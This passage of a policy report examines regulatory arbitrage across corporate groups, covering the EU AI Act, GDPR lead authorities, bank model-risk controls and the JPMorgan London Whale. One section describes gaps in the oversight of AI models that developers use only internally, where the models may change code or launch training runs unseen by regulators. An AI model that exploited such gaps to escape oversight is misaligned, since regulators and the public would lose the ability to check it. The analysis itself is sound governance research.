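| Subsidiary in Bangalore | Munich | Managers in Munich | Yes, because of where they use the output |
| Subsidiary in Bangalore | Bangalore | Managers in Bangalore | No |
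| Subsidiary in Bangalore | Bangalore | Managers in Bangalore, with final approval in Munich | Probably, if Munich relies on the ranking |
| Parent company in Munich | Bangalore | Managers in Bangalore | Yes, because the deployer is in the EU |

The group can't escape the act by moving the ranking of applicants for its Munich jobs to India. But if the parent company has been ranking applicants for jobs in Bangalore, it can take that work outside the act by handing it to the subsidiary. The same software would rank the same applicants, but they would lose the act's protection. Whether this is a loophole depends on whom the EU ought to protect. European lawmakers may reasonably leave India to regulate hiring there, but then it is odd that the act covers the same vacancy when someone in Munich runs the software.

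The German parent may also be a deployer for the Munich job. If it sets the criteria and tells the subsidiary to run the ranking, a regulator could conclude that the parent is using the system under its own authority. The parent's status matters because a German authority can inspect and fine a company in Munich much more easily than one in Bangalore.

The act is also unclear about subsidiaries that write the software themselves. It defines a provider as someone who puts a system on the market or into service, and defines both as happening in the EU. An in-house tool that runs only in Bangalore meets neither definition, so the subsidiary might not be a provider, even though Recital 22 describes systems like this one. The subsidiary would still be a deployer, but nobody might be responsible for the heavier duties of a provider, such as technical documentation.

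Third, it is unclear how direct the use has to be. Suppose a recruiter in Bangalore reads the ranking, picks five people from the top and sends only their names to the managers in Munich. The managers never see the software's output, but it has largely determined whom they interview. A regulator who took the rule's purpose seriously would probably count this as use in the EU, but no court has yet ruled on the question.

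### Chinese subsidiaries that use local chatbots

In China, staff at European groups' subsidiaries use chatbots such as DeepSeek, Kimi and Doubao. According to an analysis on Mondaq, a website for articles by lawyers and consultants, most Chinese rules on AI services apply to providers, and users have few specific duties beyond labeling AI-generated content that they publish online.

The EU AI Act could apply to the subsidiary if it uses a chatbot to write a report or recommendation that the European parent then relies on in a way that affects employees or customers in the EU. According to the analysis, the burden would probably be light as long as the subsidiary keeps the chatbot out of high-risk work such as evaluating staff in Europe. The analysis recommends that the subsidiary align its AI policy with the parent's. If enforced, a shared policy would also remove the gain from moving work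 to China.

The analysis seems to overstate one exemption. It treats a system that only assists a human, without materially influencing the decision, as not high-risk, but omits the rule that a listed system is always high-risk if it profiles people. Profiling broadly means using automated processing to evaluate things like people's performance or behavior. A chatbot that compares the work records of ten employees in Lyon is very likely doing that.

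A subsidiary that uses a chatbot this way might become a provider itself. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), this depends on how the chatbot's maker presents it. If the maker markets the chatbot for almost any purpose and does not consistently exclude high-risk ones, the chatbot is high-risk and its maker has the provider's duties. If the maker has clearly excluded hiring and staff evaluation, a company that uses the chatbot for them anyway has changed its purpose and takes on the provider's duties. A manager in Shanghai who pastes in CVs for a job in Lyon is unlikely to have checked whether the terms of service exclude hiring.

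### How a company classifies its own system

The high-risk list in the act's Annex III covers eight areas, including employment, education and access to essential services such as credit. A provider may decide that a system on the list is not high-risk after all, if it poses no significant risk to people's health, safety or rights. At least one of four conditions has to hold:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task.
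- It improves the result of something a person has already done.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing human judgments already made unless a person properly reviews them.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

A provider can decide that its system is exempt from the high-risk category without a regulator's prior approval. It must record its reasoning before it puts the system on the market or into service, and national authorities can ask to see the record. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), the record must explain why the system would otherwise be high-risk, which condition for exemption applies and why, and why the system does not profile people. The classification rules are among those the EU postponed to December 2027.

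The provider also has to register the exempted system in an EU database. Lawmakers kept this requirement in July 2026, calling registration "crucial for effective market surveillance", but they shortened the entry, which no longer has to include a summary of the provider's grounds for the exemption or a list of the EU countries where the system is available. Those two items would have been the most useful for spotting a group whose subsidiaries had reached different conclusions.

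### Two answers about one system

Suppose the German group's subsidiaries in Dublin and Warsaw both adapt the same recruitment program and put it into service under their own names. The Dublin subsidiary describes its version as a tool that extracts information from CVs and files it in a searchable database, which is exempt according to the European Commission's draft examples. The Warsaw subsidiary switches on a function that sorts candidates by how well they fit the job, which makes its version high-risk.

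Both subsidiaries may be right, because classification depends on the intended purpose and not on the code. But if recruiters in Dublin discover the sorting function and start using it, the record on file there would no longer match what the office was doing.

Dublin might also know about the sorting function and claim the exemption anyway. The draft guidelines rule out several ways of doing this. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or sales material promote the high-risk use. Adding a human reviewer doesn't by itself change the classification. And if Dublin splits the work, so that one program extracts candidates' skills and another scores them, the European Commission would assess the two together.

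Lawyers can also disagree in good faith. One in Dublin may see a shortlist as preparation for an interview, while a colleague in Warsaw thinks it decides who gets one. The European Commission's own example of the CV database is confusing, since it calls the work a narrow procedural task but cites the condition for preparatory work. The Commission published the guidelines as a draft in May 2026. The final version will not be binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the act means.

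This leaves room for forum shopping inside a group. If Dublin's lawyers interpret the exemption broadly, headquarters or a product team could name the Dublin subsidiary as the provider for every office in Europe. Warsaw would then be only a deployer, relying on a classification that its own lawyers would have rejected. A national authority could challenge the classification, but it would first have to find this record among all the others. To prevent this, a group could have one office classify each system for every subsidiary and repeat the assessment whenever someone adds a function.

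### Internal use by AI developers

Job applicants affected by a hiring tool may complain, but outsiders may not even know that an AI company's most advanced model exists if the company uses it only internally. Kwon and Casper (2026) argue in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that such use can carry higher risks than a public release. Developers sometimes use versions trained to comply with any request, and they may let a model change company code, start training runs or direct other AI systems.

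Internal use can also affect people outside the company. Kwon and Casper give the example of a company that lets a powerful model study its users' behavior and emotional responses to make its service more engaging. Those users may never learn that the model exists, which makes it hard for them to complain about it. Internal models that speed up AI research also shape the products the company releases later.

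The two researchers compared EU rules with laws in California and New York and a bill in the US Congress, and found three gaps.

The first problem is unclear scope. The federal bill would let officials demand information about any advanced model, but its ban on deploying noncompliant models would not cover those kept inside the company, because it defines deployment as giving outsiders access. The EU act does better because its definition of putting a system into service includes a company's own use of it in the EU. Kwon and Casper think this covers most internal use there. The act exempts systems made solely for scientific research, but they argue that a company using AI to speed up work on its next commercial model would not qualify. A company might well disagree, and calling commercial development "research" would be categorical arbitrage.

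Under this wording, it also matters where the company's staff are. An American developer that gives an unreleased model to engineers in Dublin is using it in the EU. If only engineers in San Francisco have access, the act may not apply until someone in the EU uses the output.

Rules built around one-time assessments create another gap. Companies usually release customer products in versions and can test each one first, but an internal system can change every day. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a system in January, then keeps adjusting it and connecting it to new tools through February. By March the system may be far more capable, even though no single change was large enough to require a new assessment. The company usually decides which changes are large enough.

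The third gap is missing information. An internal chatbot draws none of the user complaints, news stories and independent tests that a public one does. Officials often have the power to demand documents, but they must first know that a system exists. Kwon and Casper call this circular, because regulators need the information to show that they are entitled to it.

The study examines legal texts and does not show that any company has kept a model internal to avoid a rule. Companies also have strong commercial reasons to use their best models themselves. The study acknowledges that a stricter line between research and use could burden harmless experiments. Even so, a developer can profit from internal use of a model that would struggle to pass a release review like those at OpenAI and Microsoft.

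### What California, New York and the EU code require

California's SB 53 dates from September 2025 and New York's RAISE Act from December 2025. Their provisions on internal use are almost identical. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, and signatories use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's strictest parts apply to models that could pose large-scale risks.

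| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public safety framework | Must cover catastrophic risks from internal use | Same | Must cover the model's whole life, including development |
| Regular reports on internal use | Confidential summary every quarter | Same | None, and the detailed model report is due only when the model goes on the market |
| What prompts a new assessment | The company sets the criteria | Same | A material change, such as new tools, as judged by the company |
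| Reporting of serious incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Required even if the company never releases the model |

California and New York both shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York also makes large developers register and renew the registration every two years, so officials know which companies to ask. California has no register, but it protects employees who report dangers and requires large developers to give them an anonymous channel for doing so. Each state could improve its law by adding the other's provisions.

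The quarterly reports are the most direct attempt to fill the information gap. But the company writes these summaries itself, and Kwon and Casper found nothing in either law that would let officials check them against the underlying tests. Both states also require a company to review its risk assessments before it uses a model "extensively" internally, but neither defines the word. A developer could let 50 engineers use a model for three months and still call it a trial. This ambiguity resembles the question of whether Microsoft's small test in India counted as a first release.

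### Which regulator supervises an AI system in the EU

A group that can't avoid the AI Act may still have some influence over who enforces it. National authorities supervise most systems. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises systems built on a general-purpose model when the same provider makes both the model and the system.

The July 2026 amendments extended the AI Office's authority to cases in which one company makes the model and another company in the same group makes the system that uses it. Without this change, a group could have moved a chatbot from the AI Office to a national authority by putting the model in one subsidiary and the chatbot in another. The European Union says it made the change for coherence and doesn't mention arbitrage. National authorities still oversee some systems, including many that financial institutions provide.

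Companies have more choice over regulatory sandboxes, programs in which they test a new system under an authority's supervision before launching it. Each EU country must have at least one by August 2027, on its own or jointly with others. In *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, Ahern (2025) warns that countries' differing approaches could lead to "sandbox arbitrage", in which companies pick the program whose authority interprets the act most leniently.

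Companies may not have much to gain. Authorities can't relax the act's rules in a sandbox, and completing one does not create a legal presumption that the system complies. Some companies may not bother to apply. But early advice from a friendly authority that a system isn't high-risk could be worth having, particularly for a group with subsidiaries in a dozen countries. Ahern studied countries' plans as of June 2025, so the warning is a prediction. The Commission must also adopt common principles for the programs, which should narrow the differences between countries.

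### OpenAI's Irish company and the Italian case

Under the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, a company's structure has more influence over who regulates it. A company that operates across the EU deals mainly with one lead authority, in the country of its main establishment. The main establishment is normally the company's central administration in the EU, unless another EU office decides why and how the company uses personal data. A company with no establishment in the EU has no lead authority, so each national authority can act against it separately.

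OpenAI was in that position when Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily blocked ChatGPT in March 2023. The service returned about a month later, after OpenAI made changes. In September 2023 OpenAI announced an office in Dublin, and on February 15, 2024, its Irish company became responsible for European users' data. Ireland's Data Protection Commission then became the lead authority.

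The Garante kept the part of its case that concerned conduct before the move. In December 2024 it announced a €15 million fine, partly because OpenAI had trained its models on personal data without an adequate legal basis. It sent the file to the Irish authority so that it could examine any violations that had continued after the move. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and appealed. A successful appeal would remove the fine, but authority over ChatGPT's later conduct would remain in Dublin.

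Within a year of the Italian block, OpenAI's lead regulator changed while its service stayed the same. That is consistent with arbitrage but only weak evidence of it. Any large company without a European establishment has a good reason to set one up, because otherwise it faces more than two dozen authorities. Dublin also has English-speaking staff and the European offices of many other American technology companies. A record of OpenAI comparing the Irish authority with, for example, the French one would be better evidence.

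Critics say that the system lets big companies gather in a country whose economy depends on them. In 2021 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties reported that 98 percent of the major cross-border cases referred to Ireland were still unresolved, but the Irish authority disputed the figures. A slow lead authority can hold up a case for the whole EU, because other authorities can act only in urgent situations, and then only with temporary measures. Italy could act against DeepSeek within days in January 2025 because the Chinese company had no European establishment.

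Supporters reply that a single authority prevents contradictory orders. If Italy required ChatGPT to delete certain records and France required it to keep them, OpenAI could not obey both. Users can still complain to the authority in their own country. The other authorities can also object to the lead authority's draft decision, and if the authorities can't agree, the European Data Protection Board, on which they all sit, settles the dispute. In 2021, after the board ruled on a dispute over WhatsApp, Ireland raised its proposed fine from at most €50 million to €225 million.

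This reduces what a company can gain by choosing a lenient lead authority. But objections come only after that authority has investigated and written a draft, so they can correct a low fine much more easily than an investigation that never ends. The EU has adopted deadlines for cross-border cases that will apply from 2027. The lead authority will generally have 15 months, with extensions for complex cases.

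The board said in February 2024 that a company's European headquarters counts as its main establishment only if it makes the decisions about personal data and has the power to carry them out. If executives in San Francisco made all such decisions for ChatGPT, OpenAI would have no lead authority in Europe, and the Garante could open a new case of its own.

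## How banks control models across a group, and how JPMorgan's controls failed

The AI Act lets a company make the first judgment about how risky its own system is. Bank regulators have worked with a similar arrangement since the 1990s. Large banks may use their own models to estimate how much they could lose, and those estimates help determine how much capital they need, meaning shareholders' money that can absorb losses. A bank therefore gains when its model produces low estimates, and regulators have spent decades refining controls to keep banks from underestimating their risk. JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, had most of these controls in 2012 but still lost more than $6 billion on trades run from London, in a unit whose new model had halved its reported risk.

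### What the controls consist of

Suppose a bank in Madrid builds a model that predicts which mortgage borrowers will default, and its subsidiaries in ten countries want to use it. The bank first enters the model in a group-wide inventory, the banking version of an AI register. The entry lists the model's owner, purpose and known weaknesses, and every subsidiary that uses it.

Next, the bank assigns the model to a risk tier, which determines how much testing it gets. American regulators combine the size of the business that depends on a model with the importance of its purpose, and call the result materiality. The result can depend on whether the bank measures that business by subsidiary or across the group. If the model scores €300 million of loans in each subsidiary, and the bank treats anything below €1 billion as immaterial, each subsidiary can truthfully put it in the lowest tier. But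 the group relies on it for €3 billion of loans, so headquarters has to set the tier using the total.

Before a bank uses a model, independent validators, who neither built it nor profit from its approval, examine its theory, data and code, then compare its predictions with actual outcomes. If it predicted that 2 percent of borrowers would default and 4 percent did, the validators need to find out why. They need expertise, independence and enough standing in the bank to force a change. A validator in Warsaw who reports to the head of mortgage lending there may have the expertise but lack the independence and standing.

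Validators approve a model for a stated use. They might let the Warsaw subsidiary use the model only for loans in the local currency until the subsidiary has collected two years of its own default data. Software can enforce some such limits, as Goldman Sachs did when it switched off Claude for one office.

Banks divide these jobs among three groups. The business unit owns the model and is responsible for its results. A separate risk function validates the model and sets limits. Internal audit checks whether the risk function is doing its work, but doesn't normally repeat the validation.

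The feature that most limits a unit's ability to shop for a reviewer is that a refusal in Madrid can also apply in Warsaw. Local regulators worry more that staff in Warsaw will accept an approval from Madrid without checking whether the model suits Polish borrowers.

### The American guidance of 2011 and its replacement

For fifteen years, the main American reference on model risk was the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7. It applied to every banking organization the Federal Reserve supervises, in proportion to the organization's size and complexity. Business lines could keep their own lists of models, but someone had to maintain an inventory for the whole firm.

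On April 17, 2026, three American regulators replaced it. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the inventory, the tiers and validation, but it is looser in several respects:

- It is meant mainly for organizations with more than $30 billion in assets.
- Failure to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism", although regulators can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor control of models.
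- A bank with an urgent business need may use a model before validation is complete, if it tells the people concerned about the model's limitations and adds suitable controls.
- The quality of validation depends on how rigorous it is, and less on where the validators sit in the organization.

The regulators also withdrew several older documents, including 1997 instructions for examining credit scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

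The new guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents, which it describes as "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank is still supposed to control them through its general risk management. But the guidance covers a statistical model that scores loan applicants and not a chatbot that reads the same applications. A bank could use this difference for categorical arbitrage, though it has little incentive to, since the guidance isn't binding. The regulators planned to ask the industry for information about both technologies, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

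The guidance treats a banking organization as a single entity and has no section on subsidiaries that use a parent's model. British and Singaporean regulators have had to consider that case directly because they oversee many local units of foreign groups.

### Borrowed models in London and Singapore

In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, issued *SS1/23* in 2023. The statement took effect in May 2024 and sets out five principles, covering the identification and classification of models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and ways of reducing the remaining risk. The authority's *PS6/23* explains that a British subsidiary may rely on its parent group's validation of a model if it meets certain conditions.

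The British statement applies to banks incorporated in the United Kingdom that have permission to use their own models to calculate capital. A foreign bank's London branch is not a separate British company, so the statement doesn't cover it. A group could change which model rules apply by booking the same trades in its London branch instead of its British subsidiary, although its home regulator would still supervise the branch.

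The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued broader guidelines on October 7, 2026. They cover all financial institutions and all forms of AI, as Tan (2026) reports in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*. Institutions should meet the expectations on oversight and risk management systems by October 2027, and those on controls over an AI system's life cycle a year later. The guidelines include generative AI and agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, and MAS plans to consult in 2027 on further guidance for agents.

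| | United States, 2011 | United States, 2026 | Britain, 2023 | Singapore, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who should follow it | All banking organizations under the Federal Reserve | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets | UK-incorporated banks that use their own models for capital | All financial institutions |
| A subsidiary using its parent's model | Firm-wide inventory | No separate section | May rely on the group's validation, on conditions | May rely on a group framework that meets MAS's expectations (2025 proposal) |
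| Generative AI and agents | Not mentioned | Excluded | Not singled out, but the definition of a model is broad | Included |

The rule on group frameworks comes from MAS's November 2025 draft, which Bird & Bird's *Singapore* summarizes. ASIFMA (2026), a trade association for banks and asset managers in Asia, asked MAS to go further and confirm that global boards and committees could provide the oversight. It also wanted institutions to be allowed to keep their AI inventory outside Singapore and appoint a regional risk officer who doesn't work there.

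A good argument for this is that the parent often builds the AI and employs the people who understand it, and ten local committees examining the same system may only duplicate one another's work. But a risk officer in Hong Kong or London may learn late of a problem in Singapore, as Microsoft's headquarters did of one in Israel.

ASIFMA also asked MAS which AI counts as relevant to Singapore. It could be a system that supports clients whose accounts are in Singapore, one that Singapore staff use, or a feature of a global platform that few people there use. An institution that defines relevance narrowly will list fewer systems in its inventory.

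### The unit in London

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office (CIO) invested the deposits that the bank had not lent out, which came to about $350 billion in 2012. Most of the money was in fairly safe bonds. A small group in London also traded credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to repay their debts. The group's positions became so large that other traders nicknamed one of its members, Bruno Iksil, the "London Whale".

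The two fullest accounts, both from 2013, are *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*, by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, and a report by a task force of the bank's own managers. The task force had an interest in limiting the blame, and the main London traders declined interviews with the Senate investigators. The accounts agree on most of the facts about the model.

JPMorgan supervised the CIO less closely than its investment bank, which traded similar contracts for clients. The CIO's risk committee met infrequently, and people from outside the unit did not regularly attend. The unit had no chief risk officer of its own until early 2012, and the person appointed had little risk management experience. Senior managers apparently thought of the CIO as a cautious investor of spare cash, and their controls were not yet adequate for what the London group was doing.

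The portfolio's net face value, after subtracting positions that offset one another, grew from about $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion three months later. Managers had told the traders to reduce the capital the portfolio required, but selling the existing positions would have been expensive, so the traders bought others that were supposed to offset them.

| 2012 | What happened |
|---|---|
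| Mid-January | The CIO's positions push the whole bank past its value-at-risk limit of $125 million |
| January 23 | Chief executive Jamie Dimon approves a temporary limit of $140 million |
| January 30 | The bank approves a new model, and the CIO's value-at-risk falls from $132 million to $66 million |
| Late February | A separate risk measure projects a possible loss of $6.3 billion in a year |
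| March 23 | Ina Drew, the head of the CIO, orders the traders to stop |
| April 10 | The portfolio loses about $400 million in a day, after newspapers write about the trades |
| May 10 | JPMorgan announces losses of about $2 billion and goes back to the old model |
| July 13 | The announced loss reaches $5.8 billion |
| End of year | The loss is at least $6.2 billion |

### How a spreadsheet helped halve the reported risk

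Value-at-risk, or VaR, is an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose over a set period, leaving aside the worst few outcomes. The CIO measured it over one day at 95 percent confidence. A VaR of $66 million meant the portfolio was expected to lose more than that on about one day in 20.

The CIO wanted a new model because it thought the old one overstated the risk, and new international capital rules gave it another reason. A mathematician in London who had never built a VaR model before developed the replacement. It ran on a series of Excel spreadsheets, and staff copied data between them by hand.

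One of the spreadsheets was supposed to measure how much a rate had moved by dividing the change by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum instead. If a rate rose from 100 to 110, the correct figure was 9.5 percent (10 ÷ 105), but the spreadsheet produced 4.8 percent (10 ÷ 210). The sum of two numbers is twice their average, so every movement came out half its true size. The task force concluded that this probably halved the measured volatility and lowered the VaR.

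It did not attribute the entire drop to the mistake, and the CIO had expected the new method to give lower figures anyway. When JPMorgan went back to the old model, it restated the CIO's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

The 2026 American guidance excludes "simple arithmetic calculations, such as those found within spreadsheets" from its definition of a model. A VaR model would still count because it rests on statistical theory, and the sensible reading is that its spreadsheets would too. But a unit could list the formula as the model and leave out the spreadsheets that feed it, and JPMorgan's error was in those spreadsheets.

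### Why the controls did not stop the trades

JPMorgan's independent validators, the Model Review Group, noticed that the CIO ran its calculations by hand, which was prone to error. They approved the model on the understanding that the CIO would automate the process, but nobody made sure that it did. They had also seen only limited tests of the model against actual results. The CIO was over its limit and had been urging them to finish. The task force found some evidence that the validators hurried as a result and may have been more willing to overlook the flaws.

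By then, SR 11-7, under which validators need enough influence for their objections to have an effect, had been in force for nine months. The Model Review Group could have refused, but that would have left the CIO in breach of a limit that the chief executive had just raised to accommodate it.

The limits did little to restrain the CIO, which breached them and its warning levels more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012, according to the Senate investigators. The breaches involved five kinds of measure, so the wrong VaR figure hid only part of the problem. By mid-April, a measure of sensitivity to small changes in credit prices was more than 1,000 percent over its limit. CIO managers argued that the measure was out of date. When another measure projected the $6.3 billion loss, a senior risk manager in the unit wrote that the numbers looked like "garbage". The projection turned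 out to be almost exactly right, partly by luck, since the portfolio kept changing afterwards.

A correct VaR might therefore not have prevented the losses. It would have shown another breach, and managers had already tolerated hundreds of them. It would have been more useful outside the unit, because the bank-wide VaR was one of the few numbers about the CIO that Dimon and other senior managers regularly saw.

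JPMorgan could also have seen the losses building up by comparing prices between two of its units. The CIO was valuing some of its derivatives more favorably than the investment bank valued identical contracts, but the two units checked their prices separately. The bank looked into the difference after trading partners complained that the CIO's prices were wrong.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervised JPMorgan's main banking company, knew little about the portfolio. In January the bank told the regulator that it planned to shrink the portfolio, but then tripled its size and left CIO figures out of some routine reports while losses grew. JPMorgan did report the breach of its VaR limit and the coming change of model, but the regulator didn't ask why a unit that had just broken its limit was about to report half as much risk. The Senate report criticizes both the bank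 and the regulator.

### Whether JPMorgan engaged in arbitrage

JPMorgan set up the portfolio around 2006 to protect against losses on its loans. Supervision was weaker in the CIO than in the investment bank, but there's no good evidence that JPMorgan put the trades there for that reason.

The change of model is closer to arbitrage. The portfolio stayed the same, the new measure was much more lenient, and the CIO pressed for it while over the limit. In the payoff model, the CIO reduced its chance of a refusal without having to move anywhere. It also had good reasons to replace the old model, so the request alone is weak evidence of arbitrage, but the pressure for a quick approval is more suspicious.

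The corrections cost far more than a careful validation would have. American and British regulators fined JPMorgan about $920 million in September 2013, and another American regulator added $100 million the next month. The bank moved most of the remaining positions to its investment bank and recovered pay from several of the people involved. It could afford these costs because it had earned a record profit of $21.3 billion in 2012, but a smaller bank might have failed.

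### Do banks' own models understate risk?

JPMorgan's case alone can't show whether banks generally skew their estimates. Researchers can test for this more directly than the studies of banks' lending abroad could test for risky loans, because they can compare a model's recorded forecasts with what later happened.

Under international rules from 1996, a bank reported its VaR at 99 percent confidence and held capital equal to a multiple of it. The multiple started at 3 and rose if losses exceeded the VaR too often over about 250 trading days. The table gives a simplified calculation of the resulting incentive for a bank whose true VaR is 100, assuming its daily results follow a bell curve.

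| VaR the bank reports | Days a year with a bigger loss | Multiple | Capital required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 or 3 | 3 | 300 |
| 80 | 8 | 3.75 | 300 |
| 50 | 31 | 4 | 200 |

The penalty cancels the gain for a bank that understates its risk by a fifth, but a bank that reports only half its risk still gains a lot because the multiple stops rising at 4. A supervisor would be very unlikely to miss that bank's 31 bad days, so the rule relies on someone then forcing the bank to fix its model.

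Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk*, looked for this behavior in large banks' trading results. When a bank's equity capital fell, its losses exceeded its reported VaR more often in the following quarter. Honest mistakes would not obviously become more common when capital is scarce. Banks understated their risk more when the whole financial system was under stress, which is when regulators most needed accurate figures.

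German banks switched to model-based capital rules one loan portfolio at a time, which allows a tighter comparison. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2016) compares loans under the new rules with loans that were still under the old ones. The banks' models underestimated default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. Yet the banks charged higher interest on loans under the new rules, which suggests that their loan officers knew about the risk the models missed.

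Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, compared banks' estimates of the chance that a borrower will default, using large loans that several American banks had made together. The banks were assessing the same borrowers, so differences between borrowers can't explain the gaps between their estimates. Banks with less capital gave lower estimates, and across whole portfolios the gap reached 1 percentage point.

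Some banks have instead overstated their risk. *Do Banks Overstate Their Value-at-Risk?* (Pérignon, Deng and Wang, 2008) examined 7,354 daily results from six Canadian banks. Accurate models would have produced about 74 losses above the VaR, but there were only two. The banks were therefore holding more capital than the rules would have required with an accurate model, perhaps because they feared the embarrassment of a breach. Banks seem to understate their risk when they are short of capital, much as the companies that shifted production out of California were the ones short of money.

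### What banking experience does not cover

All these studies need an outcome to compare with the forecast. JPMorgan's model produced one number a day, which could be compared with the market result the next day. Mortgage defaults take longer to appear but are just as easy to count.

Many AI systems have no such answer. If the insurer's claims model flags a claim as suspicious, an investigator may find out whether it was fraudulent. If the model doesn't flag it, the insurer pays and usually never learns. The insurer can fix this by investigating a random sample of unflagged claims, but it has to decide to spend the money. For a chatbot that drafts advice to customers, reviewers may not even agree on what counts as an error.

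A VaR model also has one purpose, whereas an employee can put a general-purpose system such as a chatbot to a new use just by typing a different instruction. The 2026 American guidance suggests further analysis when a bank extends a model beyond its original use, but someone has to notice the extension. That is easier with a statistical model, because the bank usually has to supply new data and write new code.

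An inventory that lists only models is too coarse for general-purpose AI. A group that uses one language model for 40 purposes in 12 countries would list one model, but it could have up to 480 combinations of use and country. ASIFMA similarly told MAS that risk comes from how an institution uses AI more than from the model itself. But it warned that recording every use in full would be an "immense operational burden" and asked for shorter entries for low-risk uses. It also asked whether several agents running on the same system need separate entries.

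Shorter entries would make the list manageable, but whether a use counts as low-risk usually depends on a description from the unit that wants to use the system. JPMorgan's validators could at least check the CIO's formulas and price data. A reviewer who sees the entry "drafting assistant, internal" would have to read the prompts to find out whether claims handlers were copying the assistant's drafts into refusal letters.

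## What the cases share, where they differ and which controls fit them

The two tables below compare the main AI cases, with California's factories and JPMorgan's trades alongside them.

| Case | What moved | Rule left behind | What made the rule apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| California factories | Production, to the owners' plants in other states | Carbon permits | Where the plant stands |
| Uber | Road tests, to Arizona | California's testing permit | Where the car drives |
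| GPT-4 in Bing | An unreleased model, into a test in India | Review by the joint safety board | A first release or use in a new product |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Nothing; the dispute was over an exemption | The same review | The same |
| Microsoft Israel | Israeli military data, to Dutch servers | None, since Microsoft's terms still applied | How the customer uses the service |
| Alibaba and ByteDance | Model training, to Southeast Asia | American limits on chips | Where the chip goes and who owns its buyer |
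| Chinese companies using Claude | Access, to foreign units and cloud accounts | Anthropic's ban on certain customers | The customer's location, and later its ownership |
| Claude in Copilot | Processing of European data, mainly to the US | Microsoft's promise to process data in Europe | Where the processing takes place |
| OpenAI's Irish company | Responsibility for European users' data | Direct action by each national regulator | Whether the company has a main establishment in the EU |
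| JPMorgan | Nothing; a new model replaced the old one | The older, higher estimate of risk | Which model the bank had approved |

| Case | Who decided | What headquarters knew | How it came to light | Evidence that weaker supervision was a reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California factories | The owners' managers | Unknown | Researchers compared emissions reports | Fairly strong for companies short of money |
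| Uber | Uber's leaders | It organized the move | Uber announced it | Strong |
| GPT-4 in Bing | Someone at Microsoft | Unclear; its press office first denied it | A former OpenAI employee told a newspaper | Weak |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Altman, by Murati's account | Murati checked and insisted on the review | Memos and testimony | Weak |
| Microsoft Israel | The customer, with Microsoft's help | Disputed | Leaked documents | None |
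| Alibaba and ByteDance | The parent companies | They organized the move | Insiders told reporters | Strong |
| Chinese companies using Claude | Unknown | Unknown | Press reports | Moderate |
| Claude in Copilot | Microsoft, through a default | Customers may not have noticed | Microsoft's own notices | None |
| OpenAI's Irish company | OpenAI's leaders | It organized the move | OpenAI announced it | Weak |
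| JPMorgan | The trading unit asked and the validators agreed | The new figure, but not the error | Trading losses | Moderate |

The evidence on motive is strongest for Uber and the Chinese companies' training, where a government had just enforced or tightened a public rule and outsiders could compare the dates. When a single unit acts, the records that would show its motive usually stay inside the company. The weak evidence about Bing therefore doesn't rule out that Microsoft's team wanted to avoid the safety board.

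Routine internal checks revealed almost none of these cases. The main exception is Murati's message to OpenAI's lawyer, which she sent on her own initiative. But a company that stops a move internally has no reason to tell anyone, so the tables can't show how often internal controls succeed.

### Three ways a use moves

Sometimes a unit moves an AI use without headquarters' knowledge. The Bing test is probably one such case, although it is unclear who at Microsoft knew. Headquarters would presumably have objected, or at least asked questions, so the remedy is to inform it earlier and give it a way to block the work.

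At Uber, Alibaba and ByteDance, headquarters itself organized the move, so giving it more information would not have helped. A move like this needs a check from someone management can't overrule, such as a regulator or, in some companies, the directors.

A default setting or an unclear rule can also move a use without anyone intending it, as Microsoft's change to Copilot did for some European customers. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, 2026) reports similar cases from interviews with managers at 27 Australian energy, water and communications organizations. Several managers said that vendors had switched on AI features in software the organization already used. One described employees using approved tools, with data they were allowed to see, in ways that nobody had assessed. Punishing people would achieve little in these cases. The organization needs to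 keep new features off until someone approves them, and to name a person who decides what an ambiguous rule means.

It can be hard to tell which remedy a case needs. Microsoft needed a clearer rule if Bing's engineers believed that a small test was not a release, but a clearer rule would not have helped if they knew that it was one and expected nobody in India to notice.

### Police who borrowed a banned search

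San Francisco banned its police from using face recognition in 2019, and Austin, Texas, followed in 2020. Officers in both cities then asked neighboring agencies to run searches for them, as the Washington Post reported in 2024.

Austin's police received the results of at least 13 facial recognition searches, according to the Post's article as quoted on Slashdot, and one officer replied, "That's him! Thank you very much." Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others* reports that the searches came from Leander, a nearby suburb, and that some led to arrests. San Francisco's police asked for at least five searches, got no matches and faced no consequences. Their spokesman admitted that the requests violated the city's ban but said the officers had acted without authorization, according to SFist.

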